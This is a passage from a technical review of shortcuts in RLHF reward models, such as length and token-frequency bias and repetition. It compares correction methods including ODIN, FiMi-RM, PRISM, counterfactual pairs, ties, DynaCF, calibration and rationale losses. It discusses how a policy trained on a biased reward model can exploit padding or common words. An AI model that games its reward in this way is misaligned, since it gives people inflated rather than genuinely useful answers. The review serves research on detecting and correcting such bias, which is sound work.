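$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\, \exp\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

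With no leak, two equally good wordings keep their original odds. With $\lambda = \beta$, the exponent is 2, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1. Because developers often use a small $\beta$, even a weak leak could noticeably narrow the policy's language. This calculation assumes that the leaked quantity is the probability of the whole response, an assumption neither study tested. The 2025 study suggests that a preference for common tokens may contribute to the generic style of many language models, and lists its interaction with the KL penalty as an open question.

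### Words that are common in preferred responses

RewardBench is an early example of a dataset in which particular words correlate with the labels. In 2024, the word "sorry" appeared nearly 23% more often in preferred than in rejected responses in its safety category. In its mathematics category, "i", "can", "need", "to" and "find" occurred mostly in rejected responses. These are very common English words, so a model that learned the pattern would score some common words lower.

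The imbalance would let a model gain accuracy from keywords, but it doesn't show that any model did. It is also not purely spurious, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and refusals tend to contain "sorry".

Newer audits have found smaller differences between chosen and rejected responses, but mostly on coarse measures. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which refusal rates are almost identical for chosen and rejected responses, at 72–73%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the preference data behind Tülu 3, an open language model, has 119,269 distinct tokens in the chosen responses and 119,320 in the rejected ones. These totals don't rule out an imbalance in particular words, because "certainly" could be ten times as common in the chosen responses without changing either total.

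*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes a more useful check, in which the researchers paraphrased the responses. Reward models' preferences persisted, which is good evidence that the models didn't depend on fixed phrases. They could still have used topic words that survive paraphrasing. Chosen responses shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the benchmark's scoring criteria as rejected ones, although a response that meets the criteria would probably use some of the same words.

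Human judges can also favour particular words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models use considerably more after training on human feedback. In an experiment, people preferred texts with more of these words. A reward model that favoured them would be reflecting the human preferences in its training data. The study selected words by how much their use increased after training, not by how common they are in ordinary English, so it doesn't support a general preference for frequent tokens.

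*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures token-level cues in full-length responses. It counts exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the asterisks that mark bold text, and calculates the share of a response's tokens that also appear in the user's query. But a reward model could favour all of these specific features of style and wording without favouring common words in general.

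### What masking frequent tokens shows

Another line of work asks how much frequent tokens reveal about which response people prefer. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the implicit reward that DPO gives each response,

$$\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

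where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each token contributes one term. The researchers set the term to zero for any token that makes up more than 0.2% of the response text in a sample of training pairs. The model still reads these tokens as context, but they no longer count directly towards the reward.

Only 50 to 53 distinct tokens crossed the threshold, depending on the tokenizer. They included "the", "and", commas, line breaks and bold markers, and they made up 36 to 41% of the text in held-out responses. They also accounted for about half of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses.

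To test whether frequent tokens predict the labels, the researchers measured how strongly each token was associated with chosen or rejected responses in one set of pairs, then checked whether the association recurred in other pairs. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the recurring association was about five times as strong for the other tokens as for the frequent ones.

They also edited responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, and scored them with PairRM, an existing reward model that compares two responses directly.

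| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% |
| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the frequent tokens alone carry almost no usable information about the labels. Removing them also does less harm than removing the same number of random tokens. Every edited version is broken text, which PairRM wasn't built to judge, so Saini and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between versions than on the individual percentages.

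The experiment doesn't show that reward models overvalue frequent tokens. Agreement depends on which response scores higher, and frequent tokens occur in both. If a reward model adds 0.05 points for every frequent token, and the chosen and rejected responses contain 100 each, both gain 5 points and the ranking stays the same. The model would therefore have the same accuracy on these pairs as one without the bonus. Yet a policy trained against it could gain 0.05 points each time it replaced a rare word with a frequent one. To detect such a bonus, researchers would have to change how common the words in a response are while keeping its meaning fixed.

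If anything, the results are mild evidence that token frequency isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because the most frequent tokens barely predict the labels. But the study compares about 50 tokens, many of them punctuation and function words, with the rest of the vocabulary. It doesn't test whether common content words such as "use" score higher than rarer ones such as "employ".

Masking improved the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses and the score adjusts for length. The win rate rose from 50.4% to 53.1% for a Llama model and from 49.7% to 52.8% for a Qwen model. But the gain depended heavily on the threshold. In the Llama model, masking about 25 tokens gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than ordinary DPO. If the frequent tokens contributed only noise, masking half of them should help a little. Since the mask covered bold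 markers and line breaks, some of the gain might come from ignoring formatting.

### Does repetition raise the score?

There is good reason to suspect that reward models favour frequent tokens, because language models tend to assign high probability to repetitive text and a reward model could inherit that bias. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) tested automatic metrics for this bias by adding copies of a text's last four tokens to its end. Several metrics gave the repetitive version a higher score. One version of BARTScore, which scores a text by its probability under a language model, rose from −2.17 for the original to −1.89 with ten copies and −1.65 with thirty.

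Nobody seems to have published the same test on standard scalar reward models, and their training may discourage a preference for frequent tokens. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* builds preference data from small, weak models. Some of the outputs repeat tokens until they reach the length limit, and the researchers suspect that this is why the rejected responses are longer. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to penalise repetition.

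The closest evidence is an example in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), in which a reward model that scores each token separately gave high rewards to tokens in a repeated sentence, even the second time it was repeated. The paper's own model, which scores longer segments, gave the repeated sentences low rewards. This is a single example from researchers who were arguing for the segment-level approach.

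Most other evidence comes from the policy's output. Researchers often measure repetition as the share of short word sequences that have already appeared in the text. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) calculates this share for two-token and three-token sequences and uses the larger. Ignoring the commas, "28 days, 28 days, 28 days" contains five two-word sequences but only two distinct ones, so the share is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The share for three-word sequences is 0.5, so the score is 0.6. A longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, so the score can rise with length alone.

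*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a different repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 when Qwen3-4B trained on story writing against a judge that used written criteria. With the paper's own training method, the score fell to 7.5. The paper attributes such increases to judges that are insensitive to repetition, which doesn't imply that they prefer it. If a judge merely fails to penalise repetition, it can grow for other reasons, such as a policy settling on a few safe phrases.

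Repetition can also come from the optimisation itself. *ECHO* (2026) finds vocabulary collapse in preference optimisation in 14 of 17 families of base models within six times the normal training budget. It attributes the collapse to offsets that emerge in the models' hidden states during training. So a repetitive policy is weak evidence that its reward model favours repetition.

Repetition clearly raised the reward in one case. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a generative reward model was rewarded during training partly for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training it began to repeat identical critiques, and this part of the reward rose while the part for correct verdicts fell. This happened because of a flaw in how the researchers measured similarity between critiques, so it isn't evidence of how a reward model scores repetitive responses.

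### Predictable text in full-length responses

Studies of full-length responses mostly measure how predictable a text is, not how common its words are. A fairly rare word can be highly predictable in context, as "Francisco" is after "San". The studies also use language models as judges instead of scalar reward models.

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model judges overrate text they assign a high probability, both when grading descriptions of structured data and when grading grammar corrections. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why judges favour responses from models in their own family. On average, a judge gave each token in a same-family response about twice the probability it gave tokens in other responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The study does not establish whether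 predictability causes the preference, since more predictable responses might also be better written.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) limits how much this explanation can account for. It finds that post-training makes a model write more predictably but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it judges.

The closest evidence on reward models from a full-length paper concerns dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds that reward models are biased against African American Language, and its partial audit of their training data suggests that the dialect is rare there. Some models reversed their choice between two responses when the text changed from mainstream English to the dialect. This is consistent with unfamiliar text scoring lower, but changing the dialect alters grammar and spelling as well as word choice, and the preference labels might also be biased against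 the dialect.

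## How do methods aimed at a named shortcut work?

Most corrections for reward-model shortcuts target a cue that the developer already suspects, usually length. Length is convenient because a program can count it exactly. None of the methods below targets token frequency, though several would work with any cue that a program can measure.

In the February example, the reward model's score is true quality plus 0.05 per word. It scores B 1.30 points above A, of which 1.00 is for the leap-year fact and 0.30 is for the six extra words that state it. It scores the padded answer C 1.05 points above B, entirely because of length. An ideal correction would leave B 1 point above A and C level with B. With a real reward model, we can't tell from the scores how much comes from quality and how much from length, so each method has to make an assumption about the split.

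### Modelling length inside the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced an early design, ODIN, in 2024. It puts two heads on one language model. The first outputs a quality score $r_Q$ and the second a length score $r_L$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their sum and adds a term that ties the second head to length and keeps the first away from it:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell).$$

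Here $\ell$ is the response's length, and $\rho$, the Pearson correlation over a batch, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. After training, developers discard the length head and use only $r_Q$. In the February example, the length head should account for the 0.05 per word.

The objection in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* is that length and reward need not follow a straight line. Suppose responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, although the scores depend on nothing but length. The paper's method, FiMi-RM, therefore learns the shape of the relation first:

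1. Train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and let it pick up whatever preference for length the data teach.
2. Train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone. It turns the length into 32 numbers (sines and cosines at different frequencies) and outputs a prediction $\hat r$. Its loss is $-|\rho(r, \hat r)|$, so it improves as its predictions follow the actual rewards more closely.
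3. Continue training the reward model with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$, which penalises rewards that the second network can predict. The two networks take turns every eight steps, because the relation changes as the reward model does.

With the scores 0, 1 and 0, the second network could learn the peak at 100 tokens, and the penalty would then apply. In one trained model, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened.

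The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives their accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Base model | Method | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary training | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary training | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
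| | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Equal accuracy in the last two columns isn't quite the right target, though the researchers treat closer figures there as a sign of success. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and labellers make random mistakes in 20% of them without favouring length. A perfect judge of quality would then agree with 86% of the labels that favour the longer response and 73% of those that favour the shorter one. Labellers who favour length would lower the first figure and raise the second. The gap therefore can't show whether a correction stopped at the right point.

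The responses the models select are better evidence. With best-of-8 selection, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma. ODIN reached 71.4% with Qwen and 63.5% with Gemma. FiMi-RM's selected responses were also shorter than those from ordinary training, by 23 tokens with Qwen and 56 with Gemma. The win rate without length control rose too, even though a judge biased towards longer responses would have favoured the ordinary model's choices.

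Neither design distinguishes padding from useful detail. When every extra fact takes six words, the fact counter and the word counter from the February example receive the same penalty. The FiMi-RM researchers acknowledge that longer answers may deserve part of their higher score. If they do, a correlation of zero is the wrong goal.

### Penalising dependence on several cues

PRISM, the training method from Ye and colleagues, extends the idea to several cues at once. Developers first have to supply a measure $\Phi_j$ of each cue. Ye and colleagues count characters for length and calculate the share of distinct tokens for lexical diversity. They also have GPT-4o rate traits such as sycophancy, meaning flattery of the user or excessive agreement, from 0 to 10. A kernel then measures how similar the two responses in a pair are on these cues:

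$$K(y_c, y_r) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_c) - \Phi_j(y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity fades as the responses differ. The loss for a pair, plus a penalty over the batch, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r_\theta, \Phi_j)^2.$$

If length in words is the only cue and $\omega = 10$, $K$ is about 0.70 for A and B, which differ by six words, and almost zero for A and C, which differ by 27. The loss therefore favors a wider reward gap between A and B, where length explains less of the choice. But Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, and at that value the kernel can increase a pair's gradient by at most about 10%. The second penalty, which is similar to ODIN's penalty on the quality head, probably has a larger effect.

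On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, against 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on Llama-3 8B. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with deliberate variations in style, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it chose correctly in only 46.9% of the hard pairs, where surface cues are least reliable, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Style can evidently still mislead the model on particular pairs even when the correlation over the whole dataset is near zero.

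Penalizing the wrong cues can also make a reward model worse. Ye and colleagues include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness among their cues, but penalizing rewards that correlate with helpfulness works against the purpose of a reward model.

### Changing the training pairs

A different approach is to give the model pairs in which length can't explain the label. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write counterfactual versions, some with the same content at a different length and others with different content at the same length.

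At 0.10 points per word, the false answer D beats B by 3.3 to 3.0. Shortening D to "28 days, or 29 every four years without exception" leaves nine words and the same error, but its score falls to 1.9 and the preference flips to B. Kim and colleagues would add this as a training pair with B as the winner. They would also add a pair in which B beats a version of itself with worse content, such as "It has 28 days, or 30 in a leap year."

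A pair counted as length-biased if more than half of its same-content versions flipped a reference reward model's preference. About 47% of pairs did, and the final training set had 412,286 comparisons. But a flip may be justified if the rewrite lost a useful detail. The classifier that checked whether content had survived rejected only about 1% of the rewrites, so either GPT-4o-mini rarely lost anything or the check was lenient. The new labels also depend on the reference model's judgement of the shortened text, and that judgement could be wrong.

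Kim and colleagues tested the correction on human comparisons in which the preferred response was much shorter. An existing 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the preferred response higher in 24.9% of them before the correction and 49.3% after it. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but accuracy in the Chat category fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The corrected model no longer favoured long responses, but its accuracy on these tests was close to chance.

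The policy trained against the corrected model nevertheless had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained against the uncorrected model, and its responses were about half as long. Shorter responses alone don't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with the researchers' version of ODIN wrote responses of similar length and had a win rate of only 12.2%. Perhaps the corrected model judges the policy's own outputs better than the benchmark's pairs, but the experiments don't establish whether it does.

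Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, to preference data. The ties need no special rewrites if the dataset already contains equally good responses. In their linear analysis, a tie in which only length differs makes length a less reliable predictor without affecting quality as a predictor. In the earlier case, where length had a weight of 0.48 and was uncorrelated with quality, adding one such tie for every ordinary pair halves the weight on length to 0.24 and leaves the weight on quality at 1.20. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious cue, but it only corrects cues that differ between the tied responses.

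Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also use ties in their method CROME, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They have a language model list the qualities that ought to matter, such as factuality and relevance, rather than naming shortcuts. It then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the better version becomes the winner. To make a tie, they attach an unrelated question to an existing pair of answers, A and B. If the question is "What is the capital of Peru?", both answers are equally useless, so the reward model should give each the same chance of winning. A reward model with a fixed bonus per word still scores the longer answer, B, higher, and training on the tie reduces the bonus.

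This acts directly on what Mao and colleagues call the prompt-free reward. It has the same ambiguity, because B and D also become a tie even though D contains a false statement. A reward model could also fit the ties by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score, while keeping its preference for length among relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench. The largest gains were in safety, at up to 13.2%.

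### Giving less weight to susceptible pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual versions to decide how much each original pair should count. Simple rules edit the chosen response by removing things like headings, filler or repeated sentences. If $m$ is the score gap between the original responses and $m_k$ is the gap after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0].$$

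The second sum counts the edits that reverse the preference, and $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for them. The pair's Bradley-Terry loss is then multiplied by

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

Suppose the chosen response is C and the rejected one is A. At 0.05 points per word, the gap is 2.35. Removing "I hope this helps!" reduces it to 2.15, and also removing "Great question!" reduces it to 2.05. These edits change the original gap by 0.20 and 0.30, and neither reverses the preference, so $s = 0.25$ and $w = 0.75$. Removing all the padding would turn C into B, change the gap by 1.05 and reduce the weight to its minimum of 0.1. But an edited response must have at least 55% token overlap with the original, and B fails this check because it keeps only 10 of C's 31 words. A check meant to protect content may therefore exclude the edits that would reveal the worst padding.

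The dataset in which the longer response wins 62 of 100 pairs shows how far this kind of reweighting can go. DynaCF shortens a chosen response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one, so in the simplest case it reduces the weight of the 62 pairs and leaves the 38 exceptions alone. For a model that knows only which response is longer, making the lengths equal changes the gap by the length bonus $b$, and the 62 pairs get weight $1 - b$. Training then settles where

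$$e^{b} = \frac{62\,(1-b)}{38},$$

which gives $b \approx 0.23$ instead of 0.49. The preference for length halves but doesn't disappear, because the weights recover as the model becomes less sensitive.

DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When Liu and colleagues calculated sensitivity only once, before training, RM-Bench accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Sensitivity measured that early can't identify which pairs will teach the model a shortcut, because the model hasn't learned the shortcut yet.

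They also tried training on the edited responses as additional pairs, which is closer to what Kim and colleagues do. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small weight on the new pairs and to 73.8% with a larger one. Their edits follow fixed rules and keep the original label, whereas Kim and colleagues change labels, so the result doesn't show that training on counterfactual pairs lowers accuracy in general.

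### Correcting the scores after training

The simplest correction of all subtracts a fixed amount per character from the reward. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the amount from the scores themselves. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. For each length $\ell$, they estimate the average reward $\hat r(\ell)$ by fitting a line through the scores of responses with similar lengths, with closer lengths counting more. The corrected gap between two responses is

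$$r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big].$$

The correction only works if quality doesn't depend on length on average. If that holds for the reward model that adds 0.05 points per word, the fitted curve rises by 0.05 per word, and the correction leaves B 1 point above A and level with C. But if longer answers in the dataset tend to be better, and the curve rises by 0.10 per word as a result, the correction reduces B's lead over A to 0.70 and puts C 1.05 points below B. It then removes some of the credit for useful detail and replaces the preference for padding with an equally large penalty.

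Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. Results ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 9.2. Huang and colleagues found that models with stronger biases gained more. The correction needs a large set of scored responses, but no labels or further training.

The correction in *One Bias After Another* works on the reward model's internal state. The researchers collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K and had a language model rewrite each one at two to three times the length. They averaged the reward model's final internal state over the long versions, subtracted the average over the short ones and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting direction $p$, called a linear probe, represents verbosity. For a new response with internal state $h$, they remove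 the part that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the head multiplies the state by weights $w$, the score changes by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The correction is therefore large only if the response looks verbose to the model and the head gives verbosity a large weight, whatever the word count. (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* makes its correction at a finer scale, by changing individual neurons.)

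### Length bias in five reward models

The researchers tested the probe by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones that averaged 184 words. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in their short form and 477 in their long form. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in both forms.

| Reward model | Short correct solution chosen | Long correct solution chosen | Long correct solution chosen, after correction |
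|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% comes from choosing the longer one. The developers of the four newer models used data curated to remove the preference for length, and these models now sometimes choose a wrong solution over a correct but wordy one. Part of the drop may be justified if the rewriting introduced errors. The probe closed most of the gap in three of the newer models, but the change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

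The correction transferred less well to other text. On RewardBench 2, the probe from the mathematics problems cut the rank correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and length from 0.61 to 0.07. But the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and the estimates for the other three models also rose slightly. The researchers interpret these increases as undoing the penalty on length. However, longer responses already scored higher on this dataset, so a model can penalise padding in mathematics and still score longer responses higher elsewhere. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

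For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. These probes no longer hold content fixed, since the longest response may also contain the most information. With best-of-64 selection, four models chose better responses after correction, according to a length-controlled judge. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose worse ones, which won only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected choices, even though its rewards depended less on length. On GSM8K, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of DeBERTa, as no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

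Regression calibration did worse in the same tests. On the AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled all the prompts, but the average size of the correlation within each prompt was 0.12, slightly more than the original 0.10. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which only compares responses to the same prompt. A single curve for all prompts mixes the effect of length with differences between the prompts. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, calibration also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers who proposed the probe made these comparisons. Huang and colleagues, however, found that calibration improved length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried.

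Removing a direction from a reward model's internal states doesn't necessarily remove the information it carries. The researchers trained classifiers to tell long solutions from short ones using these states, then removed the direction each classifier used. A new classifier trained after the removal scored 0.51 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it still scored 0.77, so that model represents length in more than one direction. This method also failed to remove sycophancy without making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

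### What each method has to know

| Method | What developers must supply | Must they name the shortcut? | Useful length at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN and FiMi-RM | The length of each response | Yes | Any detail that makes longer answers better |
| PRISM | A measure of every cue | Yes | The same, for every cue on the list |
| Counterfactual pairs | Rewrites that change length but not content | Yes | No pair shows a longer answer winning through added detail |
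| Ties | Pairs of equally good responses | No | Little, if the responses really are equally good |
| CROME | A list of desired qualities | No | Detail whose value the list omits |
| DynaCF | Rules for harmless edits | Yes, as broad types | Detail that the edits mistake for filler |
| Regression calibration | A large set of scored responses | Yes | The average advantage of longer answers |
| Linear probe | Pairs that isolate the cue | Yes | Anything else that differs between the probe's long and short examples |

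Methods that use only a word count can't separate the six useful words in B from the 21 useless ones that C adds. Telling them apart requires information about content, which can come from rewrites, judgements that two responses are equally good, or a list of qualities. This information takes more work to collect and introduces its own errors. Only ties and CROME could correct a shortcut nobody has thought of, and only if the cue varies in the right pairs.

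Token frequency would be fairly easy to add to some of these methods. Regression calibration works with any measurable cue, so a developer could replace length with the average frequency of a response's words. PRISM measures lexical diversity, which is related to token frequency but different, since a response can repeat rare words or use many different common ones.

The reported gains aren't comparable across methods, because the experiments use different base models, data and tests. They still set a high baseline for rationale losses, which need written reasons as well as preference labels. Huang and colleagues' correction needs neither, and it adjusted 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor.

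## How does a rationale loss change a scalar reward model?

A rationale loss trains a reward model to predict written reasons as well as choices. A critique such as "covers leap years" gives the model information about content that it can't get from a word count. But a scalar reward model produces its scores and its critiques with different heads, so it can learn to write the right reason and still score responses by their length.

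### The joint objective and its gradients

To add a rationale loss, developers keep the language model's final layer (the language head) alongside the reward head, so that both take their input from the same network. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rat}}(\theta, u), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rat}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_{\theta,u}(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t}).$$

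Here $c$ is a rationale, $c_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the rationale loss. $\theta$ now denotes only the weights of the shared network, while $w$ and $u$ are the weights of the reward head and the language head. A scalar model scores one response at a time, so the rationale is usually a critique of that response.

With $\lambda = 1$, the critique loss will dominate the training of the shared network unless developers average it over tokens. A 100-token critique with an average loss of 1 per token adds 100 to the total, while the Bradley-Terry loss starts at about 0.69.

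Now write the score as $r = w^\top h(x, y)$, where $h$ is the network's internal state, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. The gradients for one pair are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,\big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}}{\partial \theta} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rat}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

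The rationale term appears only in the gradient for the shared network. The reward head still learns from the comparisons alone, and it can use anything in the internal state that helps predict them.

Suppose the internal state in the February example contains both the number of correct facts and the number of words. The fact counter, a reward head that uses only the number of facts, has the same Bradley-Terry loss on A and B as the word counter, which uses only the number of words. Their rationale losses are also equal because the language head doesn't depend on $w$, so their total losses are equal for every value of $\lambda$.

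Nothing in the rationale loss trains the network to remove length information from its internal state. Critiques often describe answers as "concise" or "thorough", and the network needs some representation of length to predict those words.

Generative reward models have a similar problem. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a judge rewarded only for matching human reasons gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning.

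### Why the loss may still reduce reliance on length

The rationale loss changes the shared network, which can make length less useful to the reward head. For example, when the model already ranks pairs correctly, the factor $1-p$ is small and the network learns little from the comparisons, but the rationale term has no such factor. If the labeller chose the longer answer for its accuracy, the network continues to learn about accuracy from the critique even after the model can predict the choice from length.

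A more accurate measure of quality also leaves less for length to explain. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Across responses, true quality and length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The network measures length exactly, but its measure of quality includes random noise with variance $v$. A least-squares fit, which is simpler than the Bradley-Terry loss, predicts true quality from the two measures. The best weights are

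$$w_Q = \frac{0.75}{0.75+v}, \qquad w_L = \frac{0.5\,v}{0.75+v}.$$

| Noise variance $v$ | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of quality | 0 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 86% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last column assumes that quality, length and noise follow normal distributions. If rationales reduce the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the weight on length falls by more than half, even though the rationale loss does not update the reward head. But the weight reaches zero only when the noise variance is zero. Reducing the weight to 0.05 would require a noise variance of about 0.08.

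The fit predicts quality, which assumes that the labellers have no bias. Suppose instead that they add 0.16 points for each unit of length. The weight on length then rises by 0.16 at every noise level, and measuring quality better can't remove this increase. At a noise variance of 0.25, the weight is 0.29, the same as for the noisier model with unbiased labels, but the less noisy model ranks 85% of pairs correctly, compared with 77% for the noisier one. Two models can therefore rely equally on length but differ in accuracy, so a gain in accuracy after adding a rationale loss doesn't prove that the model relies less on length.

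The illustration also assumes that rationales improve the measure of quality. If critiques mostly praise answers for being "detailed", they could instead improve a measure of something correlated with length.

### Rationales as targets and as inputs

In the joint objective above, the rationale is only a training target. Developers can remove the language head after training, and scoring a response then takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. In other designs, the reward head also receives a rationale as input when it scores a response, so the score becomes $r(x, y, c)$.

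When a critique is given as an input, the reward head can use its judgement of quality directly. For answer D, the critique might point out that 2100 won't be a leap year. But the score then depends on how good the critique is, and a critique writer biased toward long answers would pass that bias on. The reward head also still has access to the response, including its length.

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used critiques only as inputs, with no language loss. (They are not the Ye and colleagues who developed the PRISM training method.) They had language models write a critique of each response in 5,000 human preference pairs, appended each critique to its response, and trained a scalar model on the result. The same language model that wrote the training critiques also wrote critiques for the test responses.

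Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 16 points for a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter Cohere base model. Weaker critics helped less, and critiques from a 7-billion-parameter chat model made the Llama-based reward model worse. Critiques mostly did not help a reward model built on Command R, which already had extensive preference training. The benefit also shrank with more data. Command R+ critiques made little difference at 200,000 pairs, although 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques still gave better results than 200,000 pairs without critiques.

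The study's results on ordinary chat questions are more informative about shortcuts. After training on 5,000 pairs without critiques, the Cohere-based model chose correctly in only 24.9% of chat pairs. This is so far below 50% that the model must have been following some misleading cue that systematically favoured the worse responses. Adding GPT-4 Turbo's critiques to the input raised accuracy to 38.3%, which is still below chance, so the critiques weakened the cue's effect without removing it. Training on a larger set of ordinary pairs raised accuracy to about 91%.

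### Training one model to critique and score

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, use critiques as targets and as inputs. Their reward model scores answers to questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators ranked responses and wrote their reasons, which produced over 120,000 comparison pairs. The notes were terse, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims. The training loss is the sum of a next-token loss on the critiques and a Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. The reward head takes the expanded human critique as input during training, and the model's own critique when scoring a new response.

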